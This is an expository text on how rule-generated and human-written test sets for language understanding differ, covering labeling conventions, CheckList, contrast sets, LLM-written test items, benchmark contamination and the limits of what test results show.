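The label of an SNLI pair depends on a vote among annotators, whereas anyone can recompute the label of a generated pair from the rules. But two carefully written sets of rules can give different labels to the same pair of short sentences.

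Suppose the premise is "Every dog ran" and the hypothesis is "Some dog ran". In the monotonicity fragments the label is entailment, because Richardson and colleagues rank "every" below "some" and so allow the replacement. In the satisfiability fragments, Madusanka and colleagues state that "every" doesn't imply existence. In a village without dogs, the premise is then true, because no dog there failed to run, and the hypothesis is false. In a village whose only dog ran, both are true. The premise therefore leaves the hypothesis open, and the label is neutral. The same difference affects other pairs:

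| Premise | Hypothesis | If "every" implies existence | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dog ran. | Some dog ran. | entailment | neutral |
| Every dog ran. | No dog ran. | contradiction | neutral |
| There is a dog. Every dog ran. | Some dog ran. | entailment | entailment |

Each label is correct within its own fragment, and ordinary English gives some support to both conventions. "Every trespasser pays a fine" can be true where nobody trespasses, but someone who says "Every dog ran" normally has some dogs in mind. If a model learned one convention in fine-tuning and was tested on the other, it would be marked wrong on the first two pairs without making any mistake in reasoning. A prompted model has to guess the convention unless the prompt states it. A simple remedy, shown in the last row, is to add a premise saying that there is a dog.

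Labels from crowd workers also depend on conventions, which are harder to find. Abzianidze, Bylinina and Paperno (2023), in *Semantics and deep learning*, compare two pairs from the crowd-labeled dataset SICK. In one, the premise is "A couple is not looking at a map" and the hypothesis is "A couple is looking at a map". The other makes the same change to a sentence about a soccer ball rolling into a net. The first pair is labeled neutral and the second contradiction, evidently because some workers assumed that both sentences in a pair were about the same thing and others didn't.

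SNLI's workers were told to imagine a single photo, so a caption about a dog running through a marsh contradicts "A ship hitting an iceberg". In SICK, such unrelated pairs are labeled neutral. Abzianidze and colleagues therefore warn against training on one of these datasets and testing on the other, and they know of several published works that overlooked the difference. A researcher using a generated set can at least look up the labeling convention in the rules that produced it.

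### Control, difficulty and narrow language

Generated sets let a designer change one factor and keep the rest the same, but only if the designer notices everything that changes. In COGS, deeper nesting also meant longer formulas with unfamiliar variable numbers. In the satisfiability experiments by Schlegel and colleagues, the fragments differed in their use of negation as well as in complexity. In both cases, other researchers were later able to separate the two factors by rewriting the data by rule, which isn't possible for the habits of the 2,500 people who worked on SNLI.

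Computed labels also allow test items that crowd workers couldn't label reliably. Richardson and colleagues argue that testing a model's competence often requires data that are hard even for people but rest on sound formal principles. The satisfiability sets are an example. Madusanka and colleagues noticed that the theorem prover took much longer on sets near the tipping point than on random ones, though they can't guarantee that every set near that point is hard.

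Harder items can separate models that score similarly on other tests. On MATH 500, a set of competition problems, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 all scored between 87 and 92 percent. On the proof-writing task from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45 points higher than DeepSeek 3.1 and 59 points higher than GPT-4.1.

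This control narrows the range of language in the test data. The monotonicity fragments have a vocabulary of 119 words, whereas SNLI and MultiNLI together have 101,110. Many generated sentences are stilted, and the rules assign one reading to sentences that people can understand in two ways, such as "Someone visited every person".

Strict logic also covers only some of the inferences people draw from ordinary text. Abzianidze and colleagues report that only 30 percent of the 150 RTE entailments Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis examined were logically valid without added premises. For the other 70 percent, the reader has to supply knowledge that fragments deliberately leave out. A model could therefore get every fragment in the table right and still be poor at supplying that knowledge.

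### Whether the two kinds of test rank models alike

If generated and natural tests of an ability measure the same thing, the same models should usually do best on both. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* checks this for compositional generalisation, the ability that COGS tests. The study compares six kinds of model on 18 training-test splits of four datasets. Two of the datasets, COGS and SCAN, were generated from rules. In SCAN, a model turns commands like "turn left after jump twice" into a sequence of actions. The other two, GeoQuery and Spider, contain questions written by people, which a model has to translate into database queries.

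To compare two tests, the researchers used Kendall's τ. This statistic takes every pair of models and checks whether both tests put the same one ahead. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if they never agree. The averages were:

| What the researchers compared | Average τ |
|---|---|
| the same test, with models trained again from different seeds | 0.76 |
| two natural tests | 0.54 |
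| two generated tests | 0.22 |
| a natural and a generated test | 0.19 |

Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.19 means that the two tests rank about 60 percent of the pairs of models in the same order, while 0.54 means about 77 percent. Success on these generated tests is therefore a weak guide to which model will do better on the natural ones.

How well the datasets agree seems to depend at least as much on the task and the source of the sentences as on whether a program or a person put them together. GeoQuery and Spider both involve database queries, and earlier researchers had divided them in the same four ways, so one would expect them to agree. SCAN supplies eight of the ten generated tests and is further from ordinary English than any fragment in the table above. COGS, which is also generated, had the highest average agreement with the other datasets, at 0.36.

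### Ordinary sentences with controlled changes

Several methods combine the variety of human writing with some of the control of a generator. For the monotonicity dataset MED, as Abzianidze and colleagues describe it, a crowd worker makes a phrase more specific, for example by changing "spectator" to "female spectator" in "every spectator bought a ticket". The monotonicity calculus then determines whether the old sentence entails the new one. The worker only has to know that a female spectator is a spectator, which is much easier than judging the whole inference.

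Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrow from software testing. In their method, CheckList, the user fills in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation or names, and whose columns are three types of test:

| Type of test | What the user does | Example for a program that rates how positive a text is |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | writes simple items with known answers, usually from a template | "I didn't love the food" is negative |
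| Invariance | makes a change that should not affect the answer | replace Cuba with Canada in a message to an airline |
| Directional expectation | makes a change that should push the answer one way | add "You are lame." and the rating should not rise |

The last two types don't need a gold label because they compare a model's answers before and after the change, so a researcher can use them on any ordinary text. For the templates, a language model suggests words for a slot, as in "I really … the flight", and the user sorts the suggestions into positive, negative and neutral.

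Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment analysis programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in late 2019. Replacing one place name with another changed the rating of 7 to 21 percent of airline messages, depending on the program. All three programs failed at least 98 percent of items like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", where a phrase separates the negation from the praise. In a user study, participants who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many faults as those who didn't.

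In CheckList's templates the sentences are still formulaic. Contrast sets, which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend for every new dataset, start from real test items. An expert makes a small edit that changes the right answer. For example, one item says that an astronaut followed a normal progression "once she was picked" by NASA. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events. Formally, a contrast set for an item x is a sample from

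{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where y′ is the right answer for the edited item x′, d measures how different the two items are, and ε is the largest difference allowed. In practice the expert judges by eye what counts as a small edit.

The researchers did this for ten datasets, and the best or nearly the best models of the time lost between 4.6 and 25.7 points. Edited items might just be harder, so they also tested themselves on four of the datasets, with nobody answering items that they had edited:

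| Dataset | Task | Model: original | Model: edited | People: original | People: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | judge whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM | judge whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| QUOREF | find the person or thing a question refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES | apply a cause and its effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

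On QUOREF, people lost 6.8 points, so harder items may explain nearly half of the model's loss there. On the other three datasets, people lost much less than the model did.

Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model answers every item correctly, including the original. Consistency scores need careful interpretation because any imperfect model scores lower on consistency than on accuracy. On IMDb, the model's accuracy was 93.8 percent on the original items and 84.2 percent on the contrast items. If its errors on the two were unrelated, it would get both right 79 percent of the time (0.938 × 0.842). Its actual consistency was 77.8 percent, so on this dataset the measure adds little to the two accuracies.

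Gardner and colleagues advise against building contrast sets automatically, because a rule that reliably changes the right answer usually requires a program that can already do the task. That is true for film reviews, but within a fragment such a program exists, because the specification gives the label of every edited sentence. Schlegel and colleagues used this to make a contradictory set of sentences satisfiable by reversing a single link in a chain. Most of the items that Gardner and colleagues built by hand took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand.

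### Test items that language models write

A language model can write more varied sentences than a template and costs less than a crowd of workers. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tested whether data generated this way is as useful as data written by people. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of CondaQA and DROP, two human-written datasets of questions about Wikipedia passages. CondaQA questions are about what follows from a negation in the passage. Each question comes with four versions of the passage, including one in which the negation applies to something else and one without the negation. DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic.

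Early prompts produced valid questions only 38 percent of the time for CondaQA and 25 percent for DROP. The researchers then had the model write eight questions per passage and called it again to filter out bad ones. This raised the rates to 73 percent for CondaQA and 89 percent for DROP, which is still too low for a test set without a human check. They kept only questions that one researcher judged valid and that at least two of three people answered the same way.

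Sixteen language researchers compared the unfiltered generated questions with the originals and judged slightly more of the generated ones valid. Yet all five models in the next table scored higher on the generated questions. The DROP scores measure how closely an answer's words match the gold answer.

| Model | CondaQA: people's | CondaQA: generated | DROP: people's | DROP: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
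| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Gill and colleagues conclude that generated questions are easier, perhaps because people write longer and more inventive ones. Filtering may account for part of the gap. The researchers removed generated questions that were invalid or that people answered differently, but they describe no such filter for the original CondaQA questions, 42 percent of which the sixteen judges had considered invalid. Unclear questions lower scores regardless of how well a model reasons.

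They also conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human-written ones, even for ranking models. GPT-4o's move from last place to first on CondaQA supports this conclusion, but all five models kept their places on DROP, and the CondaQA samples were small. The percentages of questions answered correctly in all four passages are consistent with totals of only 43 and 44 questions. On this measure, Llama fell from first place to last by getting 16 right instead of 22, a difference that chance could produce.

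A stronger model than GPT-4 Turbo, which dates from 2024, might write harder questions, but they would still need to be checked. When a model only replaces content words, as GPT-5.1 did for the Japanese particle tests, native speakers can check a sample from each pattern. When an item starts from a formula, a solver can compute the label, but a person has to confirm that the English means the same as the formula.

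### Fresh items after a leak

If SNLI's test items leak into a model's training text, replacing them requires hiring thousands of workers again. A generator can produce a new test set immediately, which is one of the best practical reasons to use generated data.

However, new items don't remove every effect of the leak. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied training items that reword a test item but keep its content. Developers usually look for leaks by searching for matching text, which misses such items. The researchers searched all the data used in the later stages of training the open model Olmo 3 for reworded test items, then fine-tuned Olmo 3 and Qwen models on such items.

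Scores rose even on items from the same benchmark that had no reworded copy in the training data, but not on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, reworded copies could raise these scores at least as much as exact copies. Training on items about similar topics did not raise them. Spiesberger and colleagues call the result shallow generalisation, since the model improves at one benchmark's kind of question without improving at the wider ability.

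A fresh sample from an old generator is a set of new items from the same benchmark. If a model has trained on the generator's earlier output, new nouns will prevent it from recalling answers, but it may still have learned how that generator's questions work. A researcher who suspects this should change the sentence patterns and the sampling as well as the words. A second, independently written generator for the same phenomenon is better still. If a model does well on fresh items from the first generator and badly on items from the second, training on the first generator's output is one possible explanation.

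### What a failure or a success shows

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A wrong answer shows that a model departs from the correct behaviour somewhere near the original item, but right answers can't confirm that it behaves correctly everywhere nearby, because no set includes every possible edit. They point out that the same is true of ordinary test sets and challenge sets. Right answers on a generated test are even weaker evidence, because all its items share the generator's regularities and a model may rely on those.

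A failure is only informative if the item is sound and the model has been trained or instructed to use the allowed answers. In CheckList, BERT and RoBERTa failed 94.6 and 81.8 percent of short neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", while the commercial programs failed at most 7.6 percent. But BERT and RoBERTa had been trained on a dataset labeled only positive or negative, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted their answer as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. The models probably failed because their training had never rewarded an intermediate answer, not because they misunderstood the sentences.

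The wording of the prompt can have a similar effect. But on the satisfiability sets, Llama 2 still did no better than guessing when given clearer answer options, so the original wording had hidden a real failure.

Even when the test items are valid, a model's failures may be limited to one sentence pattern. CheckList also tests whether models can tell that two questions differ in meaning when one has "before" and the other "after". RoBERTa failed 34.4 percent of the items about eating before or after 10pm, but none of those about someone's life before or after becoming an agent. BERT failed at least 98 percent of each set, which is much better evidence that it ignored the difference between the two words.

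Establishing that a model has succeeded takes even more varied tests. Rozen and colleagues, who showed that BERT couldn't apply what it had learned about numbers to a new range, ran a parallel experiment on verbs that allow both "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". They took 28 sentences with such verbs from MultiNLI, turned each into a template, and had crowd workers fill the slots. This produced 91,000 pairs that were closer to ordinary prose than most generated items.

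After training on MultiNLI alone, BERT correctly labeled 99.9 percent of the entailments but only 2 percent of the contradictions. With 4,000 extra examples, it reached about 90 percent on the contradictions. The earlier objection about conventions applies to some of these labels. In one pair, the premise is that some allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land, and the hypothesis is that they have promised to lend Italy itself. The allies could have promised both, so the pair is a contradiction only for readers who assume a single promise.

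Rozen and colleagues then changed one feature at a time between training and test. In the first experiment, BERT did almost as well with verbs it hadn't seen in the extra examples, but it did worse on long, complex sentences when it had trained on short, simple ones than when it had trained on complex ones. In the second experiment, on numbers, sentence complexity made little difference, at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples, but the range of numbers mattered a great deal. A designer who had held back only new verbs in the first experiment, or only complex sentences in the second, would have concluded that BERT had learned the general rule.

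Advocates of generated tests can reply that the remedy is to vary more features and hold back several of them, which is easy with a program and very hard with crowd workers. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, go further than most. Their items are arguments with two premises, such as "If the desk is cool, then it is pink" and "The desk is pink", and a conclusion that may or may not follow. They combined 48 subjects, eight forms of argument, 14 families of wording, and ordinary or invented words, then removed 32 faulty items, leaving 10,720.

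They used these items to study the internal activity of two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B. At each of several layers, they searched for the smallest part of that activity that was enough to preserve the model's answers. They searched with 11 of the families and ordinary words, then tested the result on the other three families and on invented words. In a middle layer, one or two dimensions out of about 4,000 were enough, and keeping only these also preserved accuracy on the held-out wordings. Removing them reduced accuracy on the arguments to roughly chance but left general knowledge and multiplication largely intact.

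This result counts against the idea that the models solve each wording with a separate trick. Kean and Boix-Adsera also checked that the effect didn't depend on the answer labels. But one or two dimensions can encode little more than a verdict of "valid" or "invalid", and earlier layers needed more dimensions. The models could still process different wordings differently before reaching the same verdict. All the items are also one-step arguments in the same three-sentence format, so even this varied generator doesn't test longer arguments or ordinary prose.
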